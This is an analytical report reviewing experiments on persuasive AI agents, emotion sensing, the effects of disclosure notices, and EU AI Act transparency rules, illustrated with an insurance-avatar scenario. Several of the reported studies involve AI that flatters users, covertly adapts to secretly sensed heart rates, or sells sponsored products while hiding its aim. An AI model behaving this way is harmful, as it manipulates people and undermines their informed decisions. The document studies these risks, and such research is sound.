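*Whale You Go Green?* is the closest test of whether sensing the user makes an agent more persuasive. It is the MIT experiment in which avatars influenced product choices more than a chatbot did. Its 576 American participants chose between products with more or less packaging, such as two soaps at the same price. Most then discussed sustainability for at least five minutes, by typing to a chatbot or talking with one of four on-screen characters: a beluga whale, likenesses of the activist Greta Thunberg and the actor Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman. A comparison group had no conversation. Everyone then made a similar set of choices.

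The unnamed woman is the fairest comparison with the chatbot because neither had a famous identity and both had parallel instructions and the same facts. Out of four choices, people who talked with her picked 0.40 more low-packaging products than chatbot users did (plausible range 0.10 to 0.67), after adjustment for their earlier choices and backgrounds. For the other characters, the difference from the chatbot was 0.50 to 0.60, and the four characters did not differ significantly from one another. The chatbot had no detectable effect compared with no conversation.

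Participants rated the woman and the chatbot equally credible, at 4.69 out of 7. She apparently influenced their choices without seeming more believable, so a company that surveyed users only about credibility would have missed the difference.

On a questionnaire about environmental values, the whale and the two celebrities had more effect on attitudes than the chatbot, but the unnamed woman did not. Only the whale had a clear effect compared with no conversation. None of the characters made people more willing to donate or to share climate information. When 287 participants returned about two months later, only the whale group still chose more low-packaging products than the comparison group, and no group differed from the comparison group in attitudes. Some participants had talked with their character again in the meantime, so one conversation might not have been enough to produce the whale's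 lasting effect.

The experiment also can't show which part of the avatar mattered. The characters were still pictures with a live synthetic voice, so the advantage might come from hearing a voice, from speaking instead of typing, or from the picture. The choices were unpaid, and nobody received the products. The chatbot was also weak competition, because the instructions allowed one comparison involving refills and otherwise reserved figures for when users asked. The AI in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, filled its messages with claims. A voice and a picture may matter most when the AI offers little argument.

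Other comparisons have found smaller effects or none. *Whale You Go Green?* cites an immersive study in which a visible agent gave people a stronger sense of company but didn't reliably lead them to choose healthier snacks. It also cites Future You, a simulation of the user's older self, which had similar main effects whether it was delivered as text, voice or an avatar. Hackenburg and colleagues cite large studies in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive as video than as text. In another study they cite, a video conversation was no more persuasive when it included skilled, nonjudgmental listening, which a sensing avatar tries to provide.

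An avatar can be less persuasive than the person it replaces. In Wang, Wu and Ni's *The detachment of responsibility* (2026), 211 people in China received a message about pancreatic cancer screening from either a real person or a digital copy of that person. Those who received it from the copy were less inclined to get screened. They also saw the copy as less able to take responsibility for what it said, and this difference was larger when the speaker was a doctor than a blogger. Both versions of the message were one-way appeals, so the result may not apply to an avatar that answers questions. The paper also cites experiments in which virtual influencers sold products better than human ones. But an insurance customer might wonder who would answer for a mistake if an avatar told her that the rest of her bill was covered.

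### Feeling persuaded and changing one's mind

Voice agents can change people's opinions even when they aren't instructed to persuade. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), by Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 616 people in Britain rated whether feminism had gone too far or not far enough, on a scale from 0 to 10. Most then talked aloud for up to 12 minutes with GPT-4o, a since-retired OpenAI model, while the rest recorded their views without talking to an AI. One version of the model was told to maintain that feminism had not gone far enough, and another that it had gone too far. Compared with people who only recorded their views, users moved toward the assigned position by about 0.96 points with the first version and 0.38 with the second. A third version with no assigned position still moved people 0.37 points toward "not far enough."

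The researchers used another AI model to check the transcripts for excessive agreement and efforts to avoid challenging the user. They found such flattery in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the version. It was not associated with how far opinions moved, but users who received it rated the AI as more persuasive and enjoyed the conversation more. Very few conversations lacked flattery, so the study could have missed a moderate effect on opinions. It also had no text version, so it can't show what the voice added.

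Век's *Эксперимент с ИИ-звонками* (2026), a Russian newspaper report, describes a telephone experiment by researchers at Brigham Young and Purdue universities. An AI called about 4,300 Americans and argued with them for two or three minutes about spending on defense or aid to the poor, using one of 14 synthetic voices. The calls moved people toward the AI's position, but male and female voices did not differ significantly in persuasiveness. The topic mattered more, with larger shifts on defense.

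An agent's personality can likewise change how people feel about it without clearly changing what they decide. In *The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), 360 people discussed charitable giving with one of eight chatbots, which differed in whether they sounded optimistic, authoritative or emotional. The chatbot's overall personality did not affect donation decisions. People found the pessimistic chatbots less trustworthy and competent, yet tended to give more after talking to them.

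These results make ratings of persuasiveness a poor substitute for measuring what people believe or do. Any test of sensing has to measure both.

### A chatbot that read heart rates in secret

Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensed but Not Told*, measured both. Their 24 participants, recruited through university channels in Australia, wore a virtual-reality headset with a heart-rate sensor and cameras that measured pupil width. Each had four spoken conversations of six to eight minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4 Turbo. The chatbot had no avatar, because the researchers worried that reactions to a face would obscure the conversation's effect. It argued against an opinion the participant had chosen, on a subject such as education or social media, in replies of at most two sentences.

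In two of the conversations, the software gave the language model a summary at each turn of how much the participant's heart rate and pupil width had varied since the chatbot's last message, along with the participant's resting averages. The model also had instructions to infer the participant's state, choose a suitable tone, and adapt without mentioning these signals. In the other two conversations, it received neither the signals nor these instructions. The headset looked and felt the same in all four conversations.

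Participants had one conversation with sensing and one without before they knew that the chatbot could use their signals. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated its persuasiveness at 2.33 without sensing and 3.75 with it. The difference of 1.42 points is large, but because there were so few participants, the plausible range is wide, from 0.66 to 2.17.

Across all four conversations, participants also moved at least one point toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensing (53%) and 12 of 46 without it (26%). These counts exclude three conversations in which the participant started from a neutral position. The reported odds ratio is 3.2. It compares the odds of movement to no movement, 25 to 22 with sensing and 12 to 34 without it, and corresponds to roughly twice as many conversations with movement. The average additional shift with sensing was 0.57 points on the seven-point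 scale, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 1.07, so the true effect could be substantial or close to nothing.

Sensing did not seem to provoke resistance. Participants moved away from the chatbot's position in six conversations with sensing and six without it.

### What changed after disclosure

Before the third conversation, the experimenter told participants that the chatbot would now read their heart rate and pupil size. This was a level 2 disclosure because participants learned that the system sensed them, but not what it inferred or how its replies changed. They then had one conversation with sensing and one without, believing both times that the chatbot could use their signals.

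Participants' average persuasiveness rating, adjusted for sensing, rose from 2.84 in the first conversation to 3.24 in the second, then fell to 1.96 in the third and stayed near that level in the fourth. The advantage of sensing shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, a gap that could be due to chance. Participants may have become more critical once they had some persuasion knowledge (an understanding that someone is trying to influence them and how), but the study did not measure that.

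Opinions, however, moved toward the chatbot's position about as much after the disclosure as before, and there was no clear evidence that the effect of sensing on opinions had changed. With only 24 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate reduction. The notice may have made the chatbot seem less persuasive without reducing its actual influence on opinions.

One participant said they knew about the sensing but "couldn't really tell what it was doing with it." The insurance customer would be in a similar position after reading that software analyzes her face and voice, because she would know to be careful but not which of the avatar's sentences to be careful about.

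Ratings might also have dropped because participants tired of the chatbot's style. They all learned about the sensing at the midpoint, because nobody could unlearn it, and by the third conversation they had also heard the chatbot argue twice. Gradual boredom doesn't fit the sudden drop very well, though, since ratings had been rising until then. A better test would tell half the participants at the start and not tell the others until the end.

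### Whether the signals did the work

The comparison before disclosure is more reliable because some participants used the sensing version of the chatbot first and others used it second. After adjusting for order, the sensing version had an advantage of 1.34 points. But the two versions also had different instructions, so the experiment can't show that the signals themselves made the chatbot more persuasive.

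An earlier test by Wei and colleagues shows how closely the two are linked. They generated replies with and without the signals, and with and without an instruction to use them. Four researchers, who didn't know which version they were reading, judged whether each reply adapted to the person's emotion. The table gives the share of judgments that found adaptation.

| | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
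|---|---|---|
| With the signals | 99.6% | 2.8% |
| Without the signals | 15.1% | 7.1% |

The model thus did not use the signals unless told to, and the instruction had little effect without them. Together, the signals and the instruction changed the replies, but this does not show that the changes suited the person. The researchers did not test whether the inferred emotions were right, and the signals were ambiguous, since a heart can race from excitement, irritation or the effort of arguing.

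There is no comparison with a chatbot given the same instruction but another person's heart rate. If that chatbot persuaded people just as well, the benefit would come from how the model writes when data is presented to it as information about the user's state. In that case, even an incorrect inference could increase persuasion.

The conversation logs make this a serious possibility. With sensing, an average of 68% of the chatbot's replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% without it, and conversations were slightly shorter. A developer could tell a chatbot to ask fewer questions and make more statements without using any sensors. Wei and colleagues can't say whether this change in style explains the higher ratings, but it is a simpler explanation than the chatbot correctly inferring users' mental states.

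The result may also depend on the model, GPT-4 Turbo, which is several generations old. A newer model might make better use of the signals, or its arguments might be so effective that the signals added little. The two-sentence limit also left the chatbot little room for the mass of claims that made AI so persuasive in the text experiments, so tone could have had more influence than it would in a longer reply. But avatars also tend to speak briefly, so in that respect the study may be closer to the insurance call than the text experiments are.

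An older experiment suggests that an agent can become more persuasive by sensing people without inferring their emotions. According to *Whale You Go Green?*, Jeremy Bailenson and Nick Yee found in 2005 that a virtual agent could persuade people more by mimicking their gestures, even when they didn't notice the mimicry. Like the quiz avatar that reacted to gaze, such an agent has to track people's movements but doesn't have to infer whether they are frustrated.

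### Personal data and covert persuasion

Research on demographic personalization gives some reason to doubt that knowing more about a person makes an agent much more persuasive. Wei and colleagues cite one study in which GPT-4 outperformed human debaters when it had basic information about its opponent, such as demographics. But they also cite large studies in which tailoring messages to people added little to a strong generic prompt. If accurate demographic information barely helps, an uncertain guess from a face that someone is frustrated might help even less, since frustration is usually harder to establish than age or gender.

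The demographic studies are a limited guide to sensing, because they used traits such as age, which don't change during a conversation. Someone's reactions might show which argument has just failed, or when they are about to give in. Sensing may therefore help mainly with timing, which those studies did not test. For example, an insurer's avatar could notice that a customer hesitated at the payout figure and explain it before she objected, without knowing much about her.

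Covert persuasion can be much less effective than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to different versions of a chatbot for eight weeks. One version covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another behaved normally, and a third behaved normally until a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert arguments moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no policy question, while the open conversation moved it by 21.

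The covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, and the researchers argue that chatbots can't force users into openly persuasive conversations. Survey experiments assign participants to such conversations, so they probably overstate the danger to democracy. That includes the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which found 13-point shifts.

It is less reassuring for the insurance customer. She called about her claim, so the avatar doesn't have to wait for her payout to come up, and she can't easily change the subject if she wants the money. The insurer may also be hiding its sensing, whereas the covert chatbot sensed nothing and hid its aim. The customer may well guess that the insurer wants to settle her claim and still not know that its avatar is watching her face for the right moment to explain.

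## What disclosure changes in the people who receive it

After Wei and colleagues disclosed the heart-rate sensing, people rated the chatbot lower, but its influence on them didn't clearly weaken. Larger experiments on other kinds of disclosure have often found, similarly, that it changes what people think of a system without clearly changing what they do after using it. The exceptions give some idea of what a notice would have to contain to be useful.

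### What people know about persuasion

*The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) gives the usual account of why a notice might help. People learn what marketers want and which tactics they use, and they draw on this knowledge to cope with attempts to persuade them. A shopper who hears that only two rooms are left at this price may recognize the tactic and ignore it. *Regulatory Focus and the Use of Persuasion Knowledge* describes two uses of such knowledge: noticing that someone is trying to persuade you, and responding in a way that serves your own goals. That doesn't have to mean resisting, since the insurance customer might realize that the avatar is trying to persuade her to settle her claim and still accept the payout because the amount is right.

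On this account, a notice should help most when it tells people something new, points to a tactic they understand, and reaches them when they have attention to spare. *Persuasion and attitude change*, a set of lecture notes, cites work by Campbell and Kirmani from 2000 for the point that whether people infer a persuader's motive depends on how easily the idea comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have free. A customer who is listening, answering and working out what she will owe has little free capacity. Despite years of practice with human salespeople, she also probably has no experience with software that times an explanation to a drop in her gaze.

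The model also implies that people may think less of a persuader once they recognize the attempt. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) gave 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain descriptions of a political campaign's outreach. People found openly persuasive outreach less acceptable than informational outreach and more threatening to their freedom to hold their own opinions, and they trusted the organization behind it less. Outreach by an AI chatbot drew a similarly negative reaction. Nobody in the experiment talked to a campaigner or a chatbot, so it shows how honesty might hurt a company's reputation but not whether it protects the people the company talks to.

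### Telling people that the agent is an AI

Level 1 disclosure had no clear effect on whether people intended to follow an avatar's instructions in a study by Benadof, Cabezas and Schwartz (2026), *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*. The researchers asked 650 American adults to imagine that they were having a dental implant, then showed each of them one of five videos with the same aftercare instructions. In one video, the speaker was a real woman. The other four used either a nearly photorealistic avatar or a cartoonlike one, each with or without a notice that AI had generated the video.

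Disclosure had no clear effect on people's willingness to return to the same dentist when each avatar is compared with its own undisclosed version. On a scale from 1 to 7, willingness fell from 6.32 to about 6.17 when people knew the realistic avatar was AI, and rose from 5.97 to about 6.16 when they knew the cartoonlike one was. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance. The paper reports that disclosure made people less willing to return, but that result compares the disclosed avatars with the real woman.

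In *Splitting Source Evaluation and Compliance*, Sartore and Signori gave 338 women aged 40 to 80 a recommendation to book a mammogram or start psychotherapy. The recommendation came from either a human professional or a realistic avatar of the same professional, labeled as AI. The women rated the avatar as less trustworthy (5.08 out of 7, compared with 5.73 for the human) and slightly less accurate, but they were just as inclined to follow its advice (4.82, compared with 4.72).

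This conflicts with Wang, Wu and Ni's experiment, in which a digital copy of a speaker made people less inclined to get screened for pancreatic cancer. Sartore and Signori suggest that full disclosure lets people acknowledge the artificial source and then focus on the message, especially when their own health is at stake. That is possible, but they didn't test an undisclosed avatar or a low-stakes message for comparison. Their result shows that people can distrust a source and still comply with it, but not what effect the label had.

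The evidence on level 1 is clearer for text chatbots. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. A banner saying the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any outcome the researchers measured.

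One likely reason is that people already knew they were talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of the participants who saw no AI label said afterward that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and almost 30% of them falsely remembered seeing a label. If an avatar could pass for a person on a video call, however, the same label would correct a false belief. Even so, knowing the truth doesn't prevent attachment. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) points out that some users of the companion app Replika consider it a friend while knowing that it isn't human.

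### Telling people what the agent is trying to do

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested stronger banners. One warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong," and another added that this can harm relationships and well-being. Both slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their sense that it was objective. But people were still about as convinced that they were in the right, and they were no more willing to make amends. The estimates are consistent with a small protective effect, but not a large one.

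People also felt just as understood and cared for when they saw the warnings. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work through this feeling, which a statement about the chatbot's reliability doesn't change. If so, a notice might not easily counter the effect of an avatar that softens its voice when a customer sounds upset, because the soft voice makes the customer feel understood.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) tested disclosure in a sales setting. In two experiments, 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose a book to receive, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored." The table shows the results for the search page and for three versions of the chatbot that tried to sell these books.

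| | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The warning and labels lowered the share by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero on identification, and a person can see a "Sponsored" label without concluding that the chatbot was biased. This may help explain why the identification score looks surprisingly low for people who were shown labels.

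Disclosure did little to reduce sales. The labeled chatbot still sold more sponsored books than the one that hid its intentions, by nearly 15 points. A company that wants to influence people may therefore do better by admitting its aim and pushing hard than by hiding its aim and pushing less.

Participants could then keep their book or take a dollar. The researchers next explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books, and let people choose again. The share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points in all three persuasion groups. The drop was just as large among people who had already seen the labels. Perhaps people learn from a label that a product is promoted but don't think about how the chatbot persuaded them to choose it. The sponsored books were picked at random, though, so they were no worse than the others on average. The insurance customer could lose real money,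 so she might take a warning more seriously.

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* reports the opposite result, that disclosing persuasive intent reduces persuasion. About 500 people saw this disclosure before the chat, and 79% of them correctly recalled it afterward. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because given Salvi and colleagues' margins of error, the labels could have reduced sponsored choices by as much as 12 points or not at all. The experiments also differ in what the chatbot promoted and how the notice was worded.

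None of the five levels covers persuasive intent, so an insurer could provide all five without disclosing it to customers. Persuasive intent is the one fact for which there is some direct evidence that disclosure reduces persuasion.

### Telling people that a company drew inferences

The nearest evidence on how people react to learning that a company has made guesses about them comes from advertising. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Kim, Barasz and John (2019) first asked 149 people how acceptable they found 30 ways of targeting advertisements. On a scale from 1 to 7, average acceptability was 4.08 for using traits that people had stated about themselves and 3.11 for using traits that the company had inferred. The researchers compare this to friendship, where you might tell a friend that you are trying to lose weight but resent a friend who guesses it aloud, even correctly.

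In the next experiment, 348 people saw an advertisement for an online art gallery. One group was told that the advertisement was based on information they had stated, a second that it was based on information the company had inferred about them, and a third was given no explanation. Interest in the gallery averaged 3.10 in the first group, 2.52 in the second and 2.96 in the third. In a separate test, people did not expect advertisements based on inferences to suit them significantly worse than those based on stated information. The drop in interest seems to come from concern about privacy, so more accurate inferences might not remove it.

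This result makes voluntary disclosure unattractive to companies. The sentence about inference reduced interest compared with saying nothing, while the sentence about stated information made no reliable difference. Kim and colleagues found, however, that openness about acceptable practices helped on websites people trusted. An insurer might lose by telling customers "I'm explaining this because your voice went flat," though it could gain by telling them the explanation was prompted by their question about the balance.

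The study measured stated interest rather than purchases. Its participants did not need the gallery and could lose interest, whereas the insurance customer has to finish the call to get paid.

### Telling people what they feel

Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied level 4 disclosure with the E-meter, a program that estimated how positive or negative people's writing was as they typed. One version showed only a gauge for the whole text. The other also colored each word according to its contribution to the estimate. Both used the same simple model, which added up weights for 600 words and was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average.

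Before using the program, participants expected the version with colored words to be more accurate. After trying both, 37 preferred the colored words and 37 preferred the gauge, and they trusted the two versions about equally. Some chose the gauge because they thought it used the context of their writing, which neither version did. The colors also exposed errors. For example, the program marked the word "isolated" as unimportant when one person had used it to describe a painful thought.

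A bare conclusion can make a system seem more capable than it is. If the avatar says only "you seem frustrated," the customer may imagine that it analyzed the whole conversation, when it mostly measured the pitch of her voice. Springer and Whittaker recommend showing a simple result first and the details on request. They see an advantage in initially hiding possible errors while people form a rough idea of how the program works. Hiding errors may make a program more pleasant to use, but it calibrates trust poorly, since people need to see a system's errors to learn when to doubt it.

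Disclosing an inference can also change what it describes. For *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), Hollis and colleagues gave 64 people readings of their skin's electrical conductance. They told some that the readings showed how "alert and engaged" they were, told others that the readings showed how "stressed" they were, and gave the rest no interpretation. These descriptions significantly influenced what people said they felt. Participants had their own ways of testing the system but deferred to it anyway, and some set aside their judgment because they believed it had privileged information about their emotions.

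Skin conductance rises with arousal, which fits excitement as well as stress, and people's own sense of their bodies is often just as ambiguous. Suppose the avatar wrongly tells the insurance customer that she seems frustrated. She notices that her shoulders are tense, remembers that the insurer is paying only part of her claim, and decides that the avatar must be right. Her shoulders may have been tense all day, but the label gives her a ready explanation. She might now feel frustrated, or she might only say so, and we couldn't tell which from her answer alone.

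This makes it harder to check the system. In the earlier example, only 70 of the 250 customers whom the detector flagged were frustrated. Suppose the avatar tells all 250 that they seem frustrated and asks whether it was right. If the 70 agree and a third of the other 180 accept the label (an invented figure), 130 people will confirm the guess. The flags will appear right 52% of the time instead of 28%, though the detector hasn't improved. A company that wants an accurate test has to ask people how they feel before showing them the guess.

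A company could also choose which guess to show. The same ambiguous signal supports both "you seem engaged" and "you seem upset," and an insurer would probably rather have customers believe the first.

People don't always defer to an AI's account of them. In *Rewriting the Self* (2026), participants read AI versions of their own writing about their feelings. Some objected when the rewriting was so positive that it denied what they felt, and one pointed out that the model had no information about them beyond the text. In *Reimagining Personal Data* (2025), participants saw AI-generated images that interpreted their personal data, and one called this view of themselves "more objective." Images that seemed to capture participants' feelings tended to reinforce those feelings, while 12 participants said that images that didn't match led them to look at their experiences in a new way.

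People may defer more when they think a system can measure something they can't. Participants could compare the rewritten text with their own words, but they couldn't feel their skin conductance. Users of the TalkTuner dashboard readily overruled its guesses about their gender, which they already knew. An emotion inferred from a face and voice is probably more like the skin reading, because the customer can't see her own expression or hear her voice as others do. No experiment described here tested this explanation directly.

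### When the disclosure itself impresses people

*Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026) tested an idea close to Cox's earlier proposal for chatbots that show their thoughts. The researchers had 234 people ask a chatbot for help with a habit they wanted to change and with a difficult feeling. For some, a panel showed the chatbot "thinking" for five seconds before it gave its advice. The panel stressed either emotional support or expertise. The researchers used the same instructions to generate the advice for everyone.

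With the supportive panel, people rated the chatbot's empathy at 55.6 out of 100, compared with 45.8 without a panel, and found it warmer. With the expert panel, they rated its understanding and their trust in it at 71.6 instead of 61.7. Some people described the display as transparency and said it made them more willing to accept the advice.

But the panel didn't show how the chatbot had arrived at its suggestion. Its text came from a separate instruction telling the language model to write a sentence or two about its values and intentions. Some participants found the supportive panel fake or patronizing, and others were let down when the advice was less personal than the panel had suggested. Ratings still rose on average, so a company can't treat a rise in trust after a disclosure as evidence that the disclosure informed anyone.

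### How a notice can make advice worse

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) found that people generally don't discount biased advice enough, even when a human adviser discloses a conflict of interest. Disclosure can also make the advice more biased, because advisers may feel that the warning gives them moral permission to exaggerate, and they have a strategic reason to do so if they expect people to discount the advice. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments.

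Suppose an adviser earns more when a client overestimates a jar of coins worth $20. Without disclosure, the adviser suggests $24 and the client believes it. With disclosure, the adviser suggests $28, and the client subtracts $2 to be safe. The client's estimate is now $26, which is further from the truth than before. (The figures are invented.)

The strategic mechanism can apply to an avatar even though the avatar doesn't feel that it has moral permission to do anything. If a notice makes customers warier and the insurer keeps adjusting its avatar until as many of them accept the payout as before, the avatar will become pushier, whether or not anyone at the company intends it.

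One objection is that laboratory experiments leave out the feedback, penalties and professional norms that keep advisers honest. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, answer that the experiments with results favorable to disclosure are often the unrealistic ones, because they make it unusually clear that the adviser is deliberately lying. Reputation might also keep advisers honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect, and concluded that mandatory disclosure can worsen the problem and may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

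Feedback and competition do little to help the insurance customer during her call. She can't switch insurers halfway through a claim, and she may never find out what she would have received by disputing the payout. An outside auditor could provide some of the missing feedback.

### The case against mandatory notices

The broadest criticism comes from the law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider. *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) argues that laws requiring disclosure fail to inform people or improve their decisions, and often harm those they are meant to help. Their book *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) adds that disclosure "cannot be fixed."

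*TMI?* (Bubb, 2015) reviews a book on disclosure and sets out the book's reasoning. Most people dislike making complicated decisions and put little effort into them, so they skip the notices. A typical American mortgage closing involves 49 disclosure documents. Shorter notices don't solve this, because a summary can't make a complicated choice simple. Lawmakers also keep adding notices because they seem harmless, but each new one takes attention away from the rest.

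The criticism fits the first three levels fairly well. A customer who hears at the start of a call that the insurer is recording it, that the agent is an AI and that software will analyze her face may see all three notices as delays before she can discuss her claim. The criticism applies less to a short statement mid-call, just as the avatar changes its approach, though such a statement might suggest to her a feeling she didn't have. It hardly applies to disclosure to an auditor, whose job is to read what companies disclose.

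Bubb agrees that notices meant to support careful decisions often fail, but argues that the main criticism of disclosure doesn't apply to notices that work on quick, intuitive reactions, although those have problems of their own. Bubb would test which disclosures work instead of presuming against all of them. The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* goes further and says that Ben-Shahar and Schneider ignore many situations in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. The chatbot experiments support a middle position. "This chatbot is AI" had no measurable effect, but a statement of persuasive intent reduced persuasion in one experiment, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that disclosure can't be fixed.

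### What researchers have hardly tested

Most of the large experiments concern level 1 or persuasive intent. For level 2, the closest evidence is the small study by Wei and colleagues, which had no avatar. For level 3, it is the art-gallery advertisement, whose notice disclosed only that the company had inferred something, not what kind of thing. The level 4 studies used mood trackers and writing tools whose operators had nothing to gain from the user's reaction. Level 5 has the least evidence, and the closest study, TalkTuner, used a chatbot that wasn't designed to sell anything.

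None of these experiments tested telling people, during a persuasive conversation, what the software had just inferred about them and how it had changed its pitch. The persuasion knowledge model suggests this could be the most useful disclosure, because it identifies the tactic while the system is using it. The skin-conductance experiment suggests it could also be the most harmful when the inference is wrong.

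Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same sensing avatar and varying only the disclosure. One group would get no notice, a second would get a general notice before the call, a third would see the avatar's current guess about their feelings, and a fourth would see both the guess and how it affected the avatar's reply. Some displayed guesses would have to be deliberately wrong, and participants would have to report their feelings before seeing the guesses. The researchers should also count how many people accept an unfairly low payout.

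## What European law requires

In the European Union, the law limits the insurer's choice about how much to tell its customer. The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. It has a rule for software that infers emotions, but that rule requires little more than a notice that the software is running. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) regulates what companies do with information about people. It has no rule on emotions, but it may give the customer a way to find out what the software concluded about her.

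### Disclosing the AI

Article 50(1) of the AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, and corresponds to level 1. Providers must design their AI systems so that people who interact with them directly learn they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list avatars as an example of such systems. A provider can omit the notice only if the AI would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person, which is hard to argue for a lifelike face on a video call.

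The provider is the company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. The deployer is the company that uses it professionally. An insurer that commissions an avatar and runs it under its own brand can be both.

In its guidelines, the Commission goes slightly beyond the Act's wording by asking that AI agents disclose whom they are acting for as well as what they are. This would give the insurance customer a small but useful hint about whose interests the avatar serves, which none of the five levels covers. One announcement may also not be enough. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI therapy under the EU AI Act*, the guidelines call for continued reminders where users are in distress or at risk of becoming attached.

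Article 50(4) requires deployers to label deep fakes, so a realistic avatar may trigger a second duty at the same level. The European Commission counts realistic AI-generated human avatars as "persons" for this purpose, even when they resemble nobody in particular. The context would determine whether an avatar that has already introduced itself as an AI still "falsely appears" authentic.

The European Commission expects the level 1 notice to help people avoid overreliance and calibrate their trust. That expectation seems optimistic, since a banner identifying the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues.

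### Disclosing the emotion recognition

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(3) of the Act has required deployers of an emotion recognition system to inform the people exposed to it that it is operating. The notice can be text, speech or an icon, and it must come no later than the first exposure. One of the Commission's examples is a pop-up, shown before a game starts, that tells players the game will record their faces and capture their emotions. The insurer could comply by having the avatar say one sentence at the start of the call.

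The duty also applies if software analyzes the recording afterward. An insurer can't avoid it by letting the customer hang up first.

But the Act does not require deployers to give the reasons for the system's operation, as the European Commission explains in point 105 of the guidelines. Nor does Article 50(3) require them to tell a person what the system has inferred about them. Article 50(3) therefore covers level 2 and a small part of level 3, since the customer learns that the software infers emotions but not which ones. It doesn't cover level 4 or 5.

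If the avatar also sorts customers by age or gender from their faces or voices, the same article requires a notice for this too. The Act calls this biometric categorization and exempts it only where it is an unavoidable technical part of another service. A voice model that gives older-sounding customers simpler explanations might need this notice even if it doesn't analyze their moods.

An exception also covers systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crimes, so police may be able to infer a person's emotions without telling them.

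The required notice closely resembles the one in Wei and colleagues' heart-rate study. That notice made the chatbot seem less persuasive but did not clearly reduce its influence.

### Which systems the notice covers

The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one whose purpose is to identify or infer emotions or intentions from biometric data. For details, the July guidelines refer readers to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on May 19. The draft was open for consultation until July 23, according to the Commission's help page for companies, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* reports that the Commission plans to adopt a final version by the end of the year.

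Since August, companies have had to comply with a duty whose central term the Commission has explained only provisionally. Neither document is binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The table shows how the draft treats some typical systems.

| System | Emotion recognition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Call-center software that infers anger from a customer's voice | Yes | It infers an emotion from vocal tone, pitch and volume |
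| Smartwatch that monitors mood | Yes | It infers emotions, even if only the wearer sees the result |
| Game that measures players' frustration | Yes | It infers emotions from faces, posture and gaze |
| AI companion with voice or video calls | Possibly | It depends on whether its provider intends it to infer emotions from them |
| Car that detects a drowsy driver | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
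| Device that counts a news presenter's smiles | No | It only observes an expression |
| Software that infers emotions from typed text | No | The text is not biometric data |

The call-center example closely resembles the insurance avatar. The Commission adds that it doesn't matter whether the system is meant to identify the customer. Under the GDPR, biometric data must allow or confirm a person's unique identification, but the AI Act omits that condition. A measurement of the customer's gaze can therefore count as biometric data under the AI Act but not under the GDPR.

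The smile example shows how narrow the exclusion is. Tracking the corners of the user's mouth, as Anam's demonstration does, would alone be observation. Once the software converts the score into the label "happy," it infers an emotion. Under the draft, a company also can't escape the rule by saying that its software detects an angry "attitude" rather than an emotion. The definition includes intentions too, so it could apply to a sales avatar that judges from a buyer's voice how ready they are to buy.

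An avatar that reacts to a person's body without inferring an emotion seems to fall outside the rule. The quiz avatar at LMU Munich, for example, responded to people's gaze without inferring their feelings. Under the AI Act, its users would apparently be entitled only to the level 1 notice.

Because the legal definition of emotion recognition leaves out text, the more accurate inference could be the one that requires no notice. If the insurer uses one program to infer frustration from a customer's voice and another to infer it from a transcript of the same call, only the first counts as emotion recognition. In the robot study by Dragut and colleagues, the text analysis was right about twice as often as the program that analyzed faces.

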